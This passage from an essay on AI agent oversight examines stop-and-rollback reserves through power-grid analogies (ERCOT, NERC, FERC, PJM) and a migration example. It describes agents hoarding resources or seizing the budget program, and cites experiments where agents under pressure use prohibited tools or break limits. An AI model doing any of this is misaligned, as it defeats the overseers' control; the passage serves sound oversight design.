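Safety researchers worry about AI systems that accumulate money, computing and access, because these help with almost any goal. A standing reserve could give an agent a respectable reason to accumulate them. If the agent is instructed to make sure it can always comply with a rollback order, each extra dollar makes failure slightly less likely. It might make requests that each look prudent, first for $180 in case every subtask fails, then for $300 in case prices rise, and then for permanent access to the old database.

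The objection is strongest when the agent holds the reserve itself, since it could use the extra resources for other things. If a separate program holds the money, a larger reserve leaves the agent less to spend on its task, so asking for one doesn't help it do more. The agent might still try to gain control of the program, which is another reason to deny the agent access to the program's passwords and files.

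The reserve needs a ceiling as well as a minimum. The operator can calculate the ceiling from the inventory. For 40 batches, a stop and a rollback cost $90, and the overseer might allow up to $120 to cover retries. If the required reserve reached $120, the agent would have to stop taking on work and ask the overseer to check some finished batches. It could not raise the ceiling or get more money by itself. A rollback could still cost more than $120, so the overseer has to accept that risk before the work starts or arrange for somebody to add money.

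Restricting the reserve to one use limits the damage if the agent gains access to it. The budget program can block any use of the reserve except closing down jobs and restoring records. The separate credential for restoring records can expire when the overseer accepts the last batch.

A holder that keeps the money and passwords for a thousand agents is an attractive target, and one break-in could expose all of their reserves. The operator can limit the loss by giving each group of agents a separate holder, although this gives up some of the savings from sharing a reserve.

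These safeguards rest on an argument about incentives. Experiments are needed to show whether an agent trained to protect a reserve would start hoarding resources in other settings. Until there is evidence, it seems safer to train agents to respect limits set by others than to make them responsible for their own supplies.

### Who may release the reserve, and for what

A reserve held by somebody else is useful only if the right person can release it quickly. ERCOT's rules, for example, require its control room to release the Non-Spin reserve when the spare capacity available to its dispatch software falls to a set threshold. The control room may also release it to replace faster reserves that the grid has already used, or in other emergencies. A committee representing market participants approves the procedure in advance.

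According to ERCOT, each release order must name the power station or other provider, the number of megawatts and how long ERCOT expects to need them. ERCOT notifies the provider's representative that the release has happened, and posts the time, amount and expected duration on its website for the whole market. The procedure must also cover recalling generating capacity once it is no longer needed.

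An agent's operator can adapt this into a short table of permissions. The table below is an inference from the grid rules, and its limits are for the invented migration.

| Purpose | Who may order the release | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the jobs | The overseer or a named deputy, or the budget program when its own rule requires a stop | $10 and 15 minutes |
| Rolling back batches | The overseer or a named deputy | $2 and 3 minutes for each batch named in the order |
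| Returning resources to the task | The overseer, after accepting the batches | The amount reserved for those batches |
| An urgent exception, such as finishing a stalled batch | The overseer only | The amount stated in the order |

The agent does not appear in the middle column. It can report a fault and request a release, and it may well be the first to notice the corrupted names, but neither its request nor a message that someone else sends through it can count as an order. In the case Perez recounts, a stranger needed only the owner's display name to make an agent delete its files. The budget program should therefore accept orders only through a channel that verifies the sender and that the agent cannot write to.

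The record of a release should show who ordered it and when, what it is for, how much it covers and when it expires. Suppose the overseer orders a rollback of batches 31 to 40 at 2:05 p.m. The program records a release of $20 and 30 minutes, expiring at 2:35, and pays only for restoring those ten batches. By the deadline it has restored nine of them for $18, and the attempt to restore batch 37 has failed before incurring any charge. The program keeps the remaining $2 in reserve and marks batch 37 as still needing repair. The overseer can then authorise another attempt.

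The program should write this record before it pays anything, just as SQL Server logs a change before writing it to the database. If the program crashes between the two steps, the record shows a payment that may not have gone through, and somebody can check with the bank. If it paid first, a crash could leave the payment unrecorded, and the program would overstate the reserve. The agent may read these records, since it needs to know how much it can spend, but it must not be able to change them.

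The overseer will sometimes be asleep or on a plane, so the deputy needs a working login and the authority to use it. If neither answers, the budget program can still use the $10 to stop the jobs, but it should leave the rollback money and the saved copies untouched until the overseer or the deputy is available.

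## Watch for reserves shrinking under economic pressure

A separate program can stop an agent from spending its reserve, but people decide how large a reserve the program enforces. They pay for the reserve in every run and benefit from it only when an overseer orders a stop or a rollback, so they have a reason to shrink it whenever money is short. Power grids in the United States and Australia lost part of their automatic reserves over many years because power producers had little reason to provide them, even though about nine in ten American generators still had the necessary equipment.

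### How governors lost their effect in the eastern United States

A governor is a device that senses the speed of a turbine's shaft. When the grid's frequency falls, the shaft slows, and the governor opens the turbine's valves so it produces more power. This happens within seconds, without an instruction from the control room. This primary frequency response halts the fall, and slower reserves then bring the frequency back to normal.

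NERC's *Frequency Response Initiative Report* (2012) describes the two governor settings that matter most, droop and the dead band. Droop determines how strongly the governor reacts. At the usual 5%, a fall of 3 Hz (5% of 60 Hz) would take a unit from zero to full output, so a 500 MW unit with enough headroom adds about 17 MW when the frequency falls by 0.1 Hz. The dead band is the range of small deviations that the governor ignores. In 2004, NERC recommended that governors respond fully to any deviation above 0.036 Hz.

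Owners could cancel this help without removing the governor, for example by setting a very wide dead band. On 4 August 2007 the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that most of eastern North America shares, lost about 4,500 MW of generation, and its frequency fell to 59.868 Hz, which is 0.132 Hz below the standard 60 Hz. In a later survey, some owners reported dead bands of more than 0.2 Hz. A governor with that setting would not have responded even to this event.

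The other way was to run the plant on a control system that held output at a scheduled figure. When the governor raised output, the control system soon brought it back down to the schedule, even though the grid still needed the power. On a chart, the frequency drops and then stays low, a shape engineers call the "lazy L".

NERC surveyed the owners and operators of generators in 2010. About 90% of the generators had governors, and nearly all of these worked, but about half also had controls that could override or limit them. Owners and operators reported that when the eastern grid lost 1,200 MW on 16 August 2010, 30% of the capacity then running responded in the right direction, 38% did not respond and 19% moved in the wrong direction. Simulations of the 2007 event suggested that only about 10% of capacity sustained its response.

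NERC attributes the overriding controls largely to economics. Owners wanted their plants to return to the scheduled output or to their most efficient operating point, and they were free to choose this unless a contract or tariff required otherwise. NERC also found that many owners misunderstood what the settings did, which suggests that some gave up the response without knowing it.

The effect was strongest at night, when demand was low and the cheapest, most efficient plants supplied most of the power. Two failures on one weekend in spring 2012 show the difference:

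| | Saturday, 3:30 p.m. | Sunday, 11:21 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Generation lost | 1,711 MW | 1,049 MW |
| Fall in frequency | 0.072 Hz | 0.080 Hz |
| Response for each 0.1 Hz | 2,369 MW | 1,312 MW |

The loss on Sunday night was almost 700 MW smaller, yet the frequency fell further.

### The measured decline and the recovery

NERC's committees first noticed the weakening in the 1970s and 1980s. Its surveys measured the response to a 0.1 Hz deviation as a percentage of the size of the system. The response fell from 2.25% to 3.25% in 1971, depending on the area, to 0.75% to 1.25% by 1993, little more than a third of the earlier level. Experts at the time did not think the decline had made the grid unreliable. NERC's *Frequency Response White Paper* later warned that governor response in the East was "at times" absent, and that on many occasions the only help came from customers' equipment, such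 as motors that draw less power as they slow down.

NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Frequency Initiative Whitepaper* (2013) points out that the total response should have risen, because demand was growing and owners were adding generators to meet it. In March 2012 NERC projected when the response would fall to the minimum the grid needed, which two of its committees had put at about 1,400 and 1,900 MW per 0.1 Hz. A straight line fitted to the data reached the minimum between 2019 and 2024, and a curve reached it between 2014 and 2016.

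Neither projection took into account that the average response was already rising, from 2,258 MW in 2009 to 2,468 MW in 2011. NERC had also changed its method of calculation, which explains why these figures are higher than those for earlier years, but not why they rose within the three years. The rise was small compared with the variation between events. In 2013 several large grid companies began asking owners to narrow their dead bands voluntarily. This may have helped later, but the decline had stopped before they asked.

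The decline in frequency response was long, but it never used up the whole margin. By 2018 all the American grids had more response than required, though the East and West remained well below their historical levels. RTO Insider's *Study* (2019) reported that the eastern grid could maintain its frequency for at least another five years. NERC had earlier simulated a loss of 8,500 MW in the Southeast, nearly twice the loss of 2007, and found that the frequency would stay just above the level at which Florida starts to disconnect customers. That simulation did not cover a night with low demand, when the response is weakest.

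### Order 842: the equipment without the headroom

FERC's *Essential Reliability Services and the Evolving Bulk-Power System* (2018), known as Order 842, made primary frequency response a condition of connecting a new power plant to the grid. Large and small plants, including wind farms, solar farms and batteries, must install and operate a governor or an equivalent control. The order limits the droop and dead band that owners may choose. A plant must respond immediately and keep responding until the frequency is back inside the dead band, which rules out the early withdrawal of response known as the "lazy L". Nuclear plants are exempt, and so are existing plants unless they make a change that requires a new connection request.

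However, the order does not require headroom. A new 500 MW plant that is already producing 500 MW complies if its governor works, but it can't produce any more when the frequency falls. FERC calls headroom "a necessary component" of the service, but it decided that the order's benefits did not depend on every plant holding headroom and that requiring it would cost too much. A group of western state officials argued that not every plant needs to respond at every moment, so the plants that hold headroom should be chosen on economic grounds. FERC let grid companies argue for a headroom requirement in a particular case if they also proposed a way to pay for it.

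FERC also refused to make payment compulsory. Those who wanted it made two main arguments. The Californian utility SDG&E blamed the decline on the lack of payment, saying that "uncompensated costs are at the root of poor historical performance". Others said that a market would select the cheapest providers, perhaps batteries or existing plants, while the order made every new plant buy the equipment, even if another provider was better suited to respond.

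The grid operators' association replied that working governors were an ordinary cost of running a plant reliably, like maintenance and staff. It expected a market to cost more to set up than it would save, and SDG&E itself acknowledged that such a market would need complex software and measurements several times a minute. FERC agreed that the equipment was cheap and concluded that there was little to pay for, because the large cost was headroom, which it was not requiring. Grid companies may still propose payments of their own.

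FERC's reasoning is consistent, but it leaves the expensive part of the reserve to the companies that balance each area. Those companies must provide enough response, but the individual plants have no such duty. An agent's operator could accidentally divide responsibility the same way. A rule that every agent must have a tested rollback script would be cheap and useful, but an agent could comply and have no money left to run the script.

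### Australia brought back the duty and added payments

Australia's main electricity market buys several kinds of frequency reserve. AEMO (2024), the market's operator, explains that the grid gradually lost the primary control that responds to small frequency deviations, because the rules did not require it and the reserves the market bought did not include it. Plants could be paid for responding to large deviations while ignoring small ones.

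A rule change in 2020 made primary frequency response compulsory again. AEMO says this restored tight control of frequency, but plants still departed from their instructed output, and the method of sharing the resulting costs may have made some owners pay for others' errors. *Incentivising primary frequency response*, an analysis by the Australian energy website WattClarity, explains that a permanent requirement also needed an incentive.

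Regulators adopted the incentive in September 2022, and it took full effect on 8 June 2025, according to AEMO's *Frequency Performance Payments project*. AEMO calculates every five minutes whether each plant helped or harmed the frequency. Plants that harmed it pay those that helped, in what AEMO (2025) calls "a zero-sum system". AEMO announced the launch two days after the scheme began, which was too early to have measured any effect.

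Australia now combines a duty with a payment, while the United States has a duty that applies only to new plants. Payment alone isn't enough either. The American grid operator PJM has paid for reserves that failed to respond when called.

### Why nobody notices the loss

In both countries, the owner of a plant paid to respond, but everyone on the grid benefited. An owner who stopped responding saved money immediately, and the grid kept supplying power.

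A single plant's withdrawal is also too small to detect from the grid's frequency. The 500 MW unit described above supplies about 17 MW for each 0.1 Hz change in frequency, which is 0.7% of the eastern grid's average response of 2,363 MW. That response typically varies by about 600 MW from one event to another. If the owners of 100 such units made the same choice, the grid would lose about 1,700 MW, or 70% of the average.

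Texas provides evidence that owners also affect one another's costs, because a turbine that responds alone does extra work for all the others and has less to do as they join in. In November 2008 a power company there narrowed the dead bands of four turbines from 0.036 Hz to about 0.017 Hz and made their response more gradual, and other owners followed. NERC calculated that, on the frequencies recorded in 2008, a turbine with the narrower setting would have had to adjust its output 35% more than one with the old setting. On the frequencies recorded in 2009, when more turbines were sharing the work and the frequency was steadier, it would have had to adjust 23% less than in 2008.

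The same problem could affect agents, though this is an inference. In the earlier example, five teams share a $240 fund for rollbacks, and each has a 10% chance of needing $80 in a given round. If one team quietly contributes nothing instead of its $48 share, the fund can pay for two rollbacks instead of three. If the teams' needs are independent, the chance of a shortfall in a given round rises from about 1 in 2,200 to about 1 in 117. The risk is nearly 20 times as high, but on average the teams would complete more than 100 rounds before a shortfall exposed the missing contribution.

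Within a company, the reserve takes money and time from the team running the migration, while much of the benefit goes to customers, who have no say in how large the reserve is.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a general explanation for this kind of decline. He described work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe operation. Managers push the work away from economic failure by demanding efficiency, and staff avoid overload by finding easier methods. Both pressures move the work towards the limit of safe operation, as people try small variations every day and keep the ones that save money or effort.

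Backup protections can hide this movement. If a system has several, somebody can disable one without any visible effect because the others still work. How far one person can safely go then depends on which protections people elsewhere have already given up. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Separate departments had made decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, docking and timetable. Each was trying to save money or time in its own area, and none could see how the decisions combined.

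Rasmussen doubts that larger safety margins are a lasting remedy, since people adapt to them and the margins "are likely to deteriorate in unpredictable ways under pressure". Safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the effort. Rasmussen prefers to show people where the limit is and let them practise working near it. For the migration agent, the budget program could show the overseer the money and time in reserve beside the amounts a stop and a rollback would need at that moment, since a figure such as "$80" does not show on its own how close the limit is.

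The model fits the American governors well, but it draws heavily on accidents. Investigators who start from a disaster will usually find earlier cost cuts, and they seldom examine companies that made similar cuts without a disaster. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the pressures Rasmussen describes could cause it, but not that they usually do.

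Evidence against the model would include reserves that stayed the same for years under strong cost pressure, with no rule, payment or inspection to protect them, and reserves that shrank just as fast where nobody was trying to save money. The misunderstandings in NERC's survey are weak evidence of the second kind, because an owner who chooses the wrong setting out of confusion is not responding to economic pressure.

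Some reserves have also grown, including the one in Texas that the market monitor now considers too large. This contradicts a simple version of the model in which every reserve shrinks. Whether a reserve grows or shrinks may depend on who pays for it. ERCOT decides how much reserve Texas buys, but customers pay for it, and ERCOT would take much of the blame for a blackout. A turbine owner pays for the turbine's reserve but would take little of the blame.

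A smaller reserve may be the right choice. Cutting the ten-minute reserve that Texas introduced in 2023 would have been sensible, since it cost far more than it was worth. Even in the eastern United States, the simulated loss of 8,500 MW suggests that the grid could tolerate some of the decline. A cut is a deliberate decision rather than drift if somebody compares the smaller reserve with the current need, records the reasons and accepts responsibility for the result. The American decline met none of these conditions, because hundreds of owners made separate choices and nobody had decided how much response the grid could do without.

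### What experiments have found about agents under pressure

Agents add a further source of pressure, because the model itself may treat a limit as an obstacle to the task. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave models tasks that they could complete with either a safe tool or one that the instructions prohibited. The safe tool always returned an error, so a model could keep trying it, give up or use the prohibited one. The model then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. Each run applied one of six kinds of pressure, including shortages of time, money and resources. In the resource runs, the messages eventually told the model that it had less than 1% of its processing capacity or only one tool call left.

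The benchmark has 5,874 tasks on subjects such as computer security and dangerous chemicals. Without pressure, OpenAI's o3 used the prohibited tool in about 2% of scenarios. With pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 79%. When asked directly, the models nearly always said that the prohibited tools were unsafe, so ignorance doesn't explain why they used them.

OpenAI's o4-mini also chose prohibited tools more often when their names sounded harmless (59.3% of scenarios) than when they sounded harmful (15.8%), although the descriptions and warnings were the same. If this carries over to budgets, an agent may be more likely to spend from an account called "unallocated funds" than from one called "rollback reserve".

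Some of the increase under pressure may come from the model having more chances to fail. A run counted as a failure if the model used the prohibited tool even once, and a run with all 12 messages gave it up to 156 turns, compared with 12 before the first message. The safe tool's constant errors also make the test harsher than most real work.

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) began with a milder test. They had agents plan trips within limits such as a budget, and either extended the work beyond 50 steps or made the tools unreliable. Both changes led the agents to break more of the limits. Compliance with the user's explicit requirements, including the budget, fell more than compliance with common-sense ones. This is relevant to a reserve because it is also an explicit limit that an agent has to respect throughout a long run. But the test does not distinguish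 between an agent deciding to break a budget and losing track of it during a long run.

In their later experiments, Jiang and Tang made the rule conflict with the goal, for example by prohibiting flights when only flying would get the traveler there by the deadline. They report that agents gave up safety to complete the task, and that safety declined faster in models with stronger reasoning because they justified breaking the rule. As one remedy, they explored keeping information about the pressure away from the part of the system that makes the decision. A budget program does something similar if it checks the reserve without considering the deadline's importance.

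The closest experiment to a test of reserves is one on investment limits. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models on 828 cases in which an agent traded, lent money, set wages or did similar work. Some cases limited how much of a portfolio the agent could put into a risky asset. When a user asked the agent to exceed the limit, none of the models did. When the agent had a target for returns and nobody asked it to exceed the limit, two models did so in more than 90% of their trades, and two others in more than 30%.

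An operator who tested an agent only by asking it to spend its reserve could therefore be reassured but learn little about what the agent does when the task runs short. The pattern does not hold for every rule. Across all the cases, six of the eight models broke rules more often when the user asked them to. Overall, between 8.5% and 40.6% of the models' actions broke a rule.

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 consecutive periods with a memory of earlier ones. The performance target kept rising in one version and stayed fixed in the other. Some agents that at first obeyed the rules began to break them as the target rose. Both versions gave the agent the same number of chances to break the rules, so the comparison is better evidence of the effect of pressure than a long run alone.

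In these experiments, the researchers recorded whether agents chose prohibited tools or exceeded limits, but no agent held money or time in reserve for a stop order. Researchers could test directly whether pressure shrinks a reserve by giving the migration agent its $1,000 and telling it to keep $90, then shortening the deadline in half the runs and recording the balance at random moments. Until someone does this, it is an inference that agents under pressure would run down their reserves. If a separate program holds the reserve, the same pressure may lead the agent to request exceptions often, and an overseer can count those requests.

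### Early signs in the migration

Suppose the company in the invented example now runs the same migration every month for a different group of customers. Each run has a budget of $1,000, of which the budget program reserves $90 for a stop and a rollback of 40 batches. The following changes would each look reasonable on the day somebody made them:

| Early sign | What happens | What the company loses |
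|---|---|---|
| Repeated waivers | The overseer releases $30 of the reserve to finish each run | The remaining $60 covers a stop and a rollback of only 25 batches |
| Shorter checkpoint retention | To save storage, the company keeps old records for 7 days instead of 21 | It cannot restore a record if the customer reports the fault on day 10 |
| Reserve counted as spare budget | The finance department sees $90 come back unspent and cuts the next budget to $910 | The most the agent can spend on the task falls from $910 to $820 |
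| Quicker approval | The overseer accepts ten batches after 5 minutes of checking instead of 20 | The program releases the reserve for work that nobody has checked properly |
| Optimistic estimates | Somebody lowers the time for undoing a batch from 3 minutes to 2 without a test | The agent reserves 80 minutes for a rollback that takes 2 hours |

One of these changes can lead to another. Suppose the task costs $850. Under the original budget the agent can spend up to $910, so it can finish. After the finance department's cut, it has to stop at $820, which is $30 short. The overseer can either leave the migration unfinished or release $30 from the reserve, and will probably release the money. By the third month the waiver is routine, and the company has in effect reduced the reserve by a third without anyone deciding to.

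The budget should therefore list the reserve on a separate line and mark the unspent amount as held for a stop or rollback, not as a saving. Every waiver should have a reason and an expiry date and apply to only one run. If the overseer grants the same waiver in two consecutive runs, someone not responsible for the deadline should review it before the third. That person can restore the reserve, raise the budget or openly approve a smaller reserve.

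A smaller reserve may be justified. If several real rollbacks had cost $1.50 a batch instead of $2, the company could reduce its reserve for 40 batches from $80 to $60 and still undo all of them. It should record these costs and go back to the higher figure if later rollbacks cost more.

A reserve can also shrink relative to need while its amount stays the same, much as the eastern grid's response failed to keep up with demand. If the migration grows from 40 batches to 60 and the rollback reserve stays at $80, the reserve covers only two-thirds of the $120 that a full rollback would cost. The company should track each reserve of time, money, storage and people as a share of current need. If an engineer was on call for one migration last year and is on call for three this year, the staff list hasn't changed, but the engineer can still check only one rollback at a time.

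## Test whether the reserve answers when called

A full reserve can still fail if the people, equipment or permissions behind it don't work when it is needed. The best public evidence comes from PJM, which runs the power grid in 13 US states and Washington DC and publishes how much of its reserve responded each time it was called.

PJM buys "synchronized reserve" from generators that are already connected to the grid and from customers who can quickly cut their demand. These providers must deliver in full within 10 minutes, and PJM pays them for standing ready. In October 2022, PJM changed its rules for buying and pricing reserves. Hatch (2025), in *Synchronized Reserve Requirement for Reliability*, reports that the average response rate fell from 70% before the change to 54% after it. This rate is the amount providers delivered as a percentage of what PJM expected in the time the event lasted.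 For an event of 10 minutes or more, PJM expects everything they promised.

This weakness mattered on 23 December 2022, when PJM lost more than 1,500 MW of generation in an hour during a severe winter storm and called on its reserve at 4:17 p.m. Two more units tripped at 4:58, and three others over the next nine minutes. PJM also asked its neighbours for 1,500 MW. It recovered 52 seconds after the 15-minute limit in the North American standard, according to the timeline in Hatch (2023), *Synchronized Reserve Event Performance*. The unit failures contributed to the delay, but a better response from the reserve would probably have kept PJM within the limit.

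In May 2023 PJM raised its reserve requirement to 130% of the largest single contingency, but that was not enough to make up for a response rate of 54%. Suppose the largest contingency is a loss of 1,500 MW and the event lasts at least 10 minutes. PJM would buy 1,950 MW of reserve and receive 1,053 MW, which covers 70% of the loss (1.3 × 0.54 = 0.70). To receive 1,500 MW, it would need to buy about 2,780 MW, or 185% of the loss.

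### Why providers failed to respond

PJM and its independent market monitor, a company that checks how the market works, asked generator owners what had gone wrong. *Synchronized Reserve Event Performance Generator Outreach* (Pilong, 2023) lists the causes they found. The right-hand column below is an inference about how similar failures could affect the invented migration.

| Cause | At PJM | In the migration |
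|---|---|---|
| Staff did not know the procedure | Operators in the owners' control centres did not know what to do when PJM called | The deputy has never used the stop command |
| Late messages | The control centre was slow to tell the power station | The order waits in an inbox that nobody is watching |
| Wrong parameters | Owners had told PJM that their units could raise output faster than they could | A rollback takes 5 minutes a batch, not 3 |
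| Following the ordinary signal | Units kept following their normal dispatch instructions instead of delivering the reserve | The copying jobs take the next batch from the queue after the stop order |

None of these failures would show up in a count of the megawatts in reserve. PJM's remedies included mandatory training, corrected parameters and an electronic signal that owners could request. In December 2024 it also changed the software that sends automatic instructions to generators.

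The market monitor has continued to ask owners why their reserves fell short. *March 1, 2026 Synchronized Reserve Performance Inquiry Results* (Romero Luna and Hyatt, 2026) lists the causes for ten events between July 2024 and November 2025. Wrong parameters caused about 30% of the combined shortfall, faulty hardware or software 22%, communication problems 18% and staff errors 16%. Most of the rest came from equipment that needed time to switch on or change direction. More than four-fifths of the communication shortfall occurred in one event, on 8 July 2024, and communication problems have since faded. Staff errors have persisted, which suggests that a faster signal helps only if the person receiving it knows what to do.

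### What the response rate measures

PJM's recent figures look poor, especially for 2026. *2025 Third Quarter Synchronized Reserve Performance* (Kimmel, 2025) and *2026 First Quarter Synchronized Reserve Performance* (Kimmel, 2026) report these figures, which compare delivery with the full amount promised, however short the event.

| Period | Number of events | Generators' response in all events | Events of 10 minutes or more | Generators' response in those events |
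|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | 19 | 62% | 4 | 75% |
| January to March 2026 | 8 | 48% | 1 | 69% |

Most events end before providers have had their full 10 minutes to respond. On 30 January 2026, PJM called on the reserve for 4 minutes and 37 seconds, and generators delivered 47% of what they had promised. PJM assumes that output rises evenly over 10 minutes, so this was 102% of what it expected in that time.

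On that basis, Kimmel's figures add up to generators delivering about 79% of the expected amount in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 85% in the third quarter of 2025. The fall from 62% to 48% is therefore due more to shorter events than to worse performance. The earlier averages of 70% and 54% also measure response against the expected amount. The 54% should therefore be compared with the 79% rather than the 48%, so providers have probably improved since 2023.

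But lack of time doesn't explain every failure. In an event on 5 March 2026 that lasted just under 4 minutes, generators delivered 13% of their promised reserve, which was only 34% of what PJM expected by then.

The market monitor has a different objection. PJM caps each unit's response at the amount it promised, so extra power from one unit can't make up for a shortfall at another. If two units each promise 10 MW and deliver 15 MW and 5 MW, the grid receives all 20 MW, but PJM records a response of 75%. Romero Luna and Hyatt argue that this "artificially understates performance". Their figures for four events show how much the cap can matter:

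| Event | Response with the cap | Response counting over-delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2024 | 46% | 50% |
| 10 November 2024 | 77% | 121% |
| 25 September 2025 | 77% | 99% |
| 1 March 2026 | 72% | 91% |

A reserve can appear large enough by one measure and too small by another. If the reserve must equal 120% of the largest contingency, a 72% response would cover 86% of the loss, and a 91% response would cover 109%.

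The monitor's measure is better for judging whether the grid received enough power, and PJM's is better for judging whether each owner kept its promise. Over-delivery is also unreliable because nobody has promised it, and on 8 July 2024 it added only 4 percentage points.

For an agent, the capped measure is usually the right one. If a rollback restores the contact details ahead of schedule but leaves the payment records corrupted, the extra speed doesn't help customers whose payments are wrong. The operator should therefore count each batch as restored or not, and never let a good result on one batch offset a failure on another.

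### Penalties and the size of the requirement

A provider that falls short must return some of the money it earned for standing ready, in proportion to the megawatts it failed to deliver. The refund covers the day of the event and a period before it. A provider owes nothing if the event lasts less than 10 minutes (Barrett, 2026, *Additional Details on PJM's Proposed Solutions for Synchronized Reserves*). Penalties totaled $2.35 million for January to September 2025 and $330,003 for the first quarter of 2026, all of it for the event on 1 March.

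Under these rules, a provider that never responds can still make a profit. PJM (2026) gives the example of such a unit that holds a reserve assignment half the time. When PJM calls, the unit has a 50% chance of having no assignment, in which case it keeps what it has earned. It also keeps its earnings after every short event.

PJM has proposed charging at least $1,910 for each missing megawatt. That is roughly what customers paid in 2025 to keep a megawatt in reserve for 18 days, the average time between events. If the price of energy went above $1,910 in the half hour after the call, PJM would use that price instead. It would also forgive a shortfall of up to 5% of the assigned amount. In Barrett's example, a unit assigned 20 MW of reserve delivers only 17 MW. PJM would forgive 1 MW and charge $3,820 for the other two.

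PJM also adjusts its requirement based on the results. Under the version of the rule that Hatch describes, PJM averages the response over three qualifying events. If the average is above 75%, it reduces the extra 30% by 10 percentage points. It makes larger cuts above 85% and 95%, and adds 10 points back if the average falls below 70%. By August 2026 the requirement was 120% of the largest contingency, according to Barrett (2026), *Reserve Certainty Senior Task Force Overview and Proposal First Read*.

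An event shorter than 10 minutes qualifies only if providers delivered at least 75%. This makes some sense, since a good response in a short time is stronger evidence than a poor one. But leaving out poor responses to short events can bias the average upward, so the requirement may end up too small.

The market monitor objects to the blanket 30% increase because customers pay for more reserve while the units that caused the problem go on as before. *IMM Reserve Performance Proposal* (Hyatt, 2026) would instead count each unit only at the share it has shown it can deliver, based on the best of its three latest results. If that share was 85%, PJM would count and pay for 85% of the reserve it assigned to the unit. From May 2023 to December 2025, this method would have discounted an average of 210 MW, whereas the blanket increase added 493 MW. Eleven of the 27 five-minute intervals that were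 short of reserve would still have been short.

Hyatt's proposal would also create a performance test that owners could request. Without one, PJM learns how its reserve performs only during real events. Kimmel (2026), in *2026 Second Quarter Synchronized Reserve Performance*, records no events from April to June 2026, so PJM gained no new evidence that quarter.

### A drill for agents

An agent's operator will probably need the reserve far less often than PJM does, and so has even more reason to test it. The following procedure for the migration agent is inferred from the grid's experience.

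1. Choose a bad moment. The operator draws up a list and picks from it at random, so that neither the agent nor the staff can prepare.
2. Send a stop order without warning, through the channel and with the command that the overseer would use in an emergency. Let the shutdown finish, because a drill that ends after 5 minutes can't show whether the copying jobs would close down within 15.
3. Order a full rollback on a copy of both databases.
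4. Record the time and money used and the share of records restored.
5. Fix what went wrong, adjust the reserve and repeat the drill.

*UndoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use tools, is useful for finding bad moments. It has 36 scenarios in which something fails before a change to an outside system, during it, or after the system has saved the change but before the agent receives confirmation. The last of these is especially awkward for the migration, because the agent may leave a batch out of the rollback if it doesn't know that the new database has accepted it. Other bad moments are the end of the run, when the agent has 40 batches to undo and little money left, and the middle of the night, when only the deputy is on call.

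The copy must have no connection to customers, payment services or email. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent restored to a checkpoint may repeat an earlier request in slightly different words. The outside service may then treat the request as new, so the agent could refund a real customer twice during a drill. Simulated services avoid this risk, but testing with them can't show that the real refund service is slow or that its password has expired. The operator should check the real passwords separately, with a harmless request.

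A program, not the agent, should compare the restored records with the saved originals. For such tests, database engineers set the longest acceptable recovery time and the largest acceptable loss of recent data. Ding and colleagues note that research on agents' memory has not adopted these measures. For the migration, data loss would include any customer edits the rollback erased. The operator can make a few test edits in the copy and check whether they survive the rollback.

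If the tester gives the stop order in a drill, the drill does not show whether anyone else would have given it. Perez recounts how a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The operator should therefore sometimes plant a fault, such as misspelt names, in a test run without telling anyone, and measure how long the overseer takes to notice it and order a stop.

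Drills use resources too. If the company ran the migration monthly and held one full drill each quarter, the drill would spend $90 on the stop and rollback, or 3% of the $3,000 budgeted for the quarter's three runs. The copy would also need machines and storage. The money for drills should come from a separate budget, because a drill that spent the reserve would leave the live run without one.

### Scale the reserve by the result

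Suppose the agent uses up the $80 and 2 hours reserved for the rollback but restores only 62% of the records, the same rate as PJM's generators in 2025. If each remaining record takes as much money and time to restore, the full rollback needs $80 ÷ 0.62, or about $129, and about 3 hours 14 minutes in total.

| | Before the drill | After the drill |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the rollback | $80 | $129 |
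| Time for the rollback | 2 hours | 3 hours 14 minutes |
| Highest bill, leaving $10 for the stop | $910 | $861 |
| Latest time for work, leaving 15 minutes for the stop | 7.75 hours | About 6.5 hours |

Adding 30%, as PJM did, would give only $104, enough to restore about 81% of the records at this rate. The $129 also exceeds the overseer's $120 ceiling for the whole reserve. Unless the overseer raises the ceiling, the agent can have no more than 34 unapproved batches at a time, because undoing each one now costs about $3.23.

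Dividing by the response rate makes sense only if more money and time would have finished the job. If the rollback stopped at 62% because a password had expired, it would stop at the same point with a reserve of $129. The market monitor's criticism of PJM applies here, since a blanket increase can hide a repairable fault. It is better to fix the password, repeat the drill and scale by the new result. If the repeat drill reached 95%, the reserve would need to be only $84.

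Several drills will give different results. If the response rates are 62%, 80% and 90%, the average implies a reserve of $103, the best result $89 and the worst $129. The worst result is the safer choice unless the operator has found and removed its cause, because an agent's overseer may need the reserve only once. Hyatt uses the best result, which may be a fair way to pay power stations because it allows for occasional bad luck.

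A perfect record also deserves some caution, because an agent that would fail one rollback in four still has about a 6% chance of passing ten drills in a row.

### How models behave when somebody interrupts them

Researchers have begun to test how models respond to interruptions, though not yet with a reserve. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), Wu, Miroyan and colleagues took models that write out their reasoning before answering and interrupted them partway through mathematics and programming problems. They demanded an immediate answer, asked the model to hurry, or changed the problem. Each kind of interruption caused a different failure.

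When Wu and colleagues cut the reasoning off early on hard problems, the models often kept reasoning inside their answers, which could be up to ten times as long as usual. They call this "reasoning leakage". An operator who reserved only enough tokens for a short final reply would run out.

When told to hurry, some models stopped reasoning almost at once and answered wrongly, even though they were free to continue. This "panic" reduced accuracy by up to 30% on the harder tasks. A stop order that stresses urgency might similarly lead an agent to skip shutdown steps, though the study did not test that.

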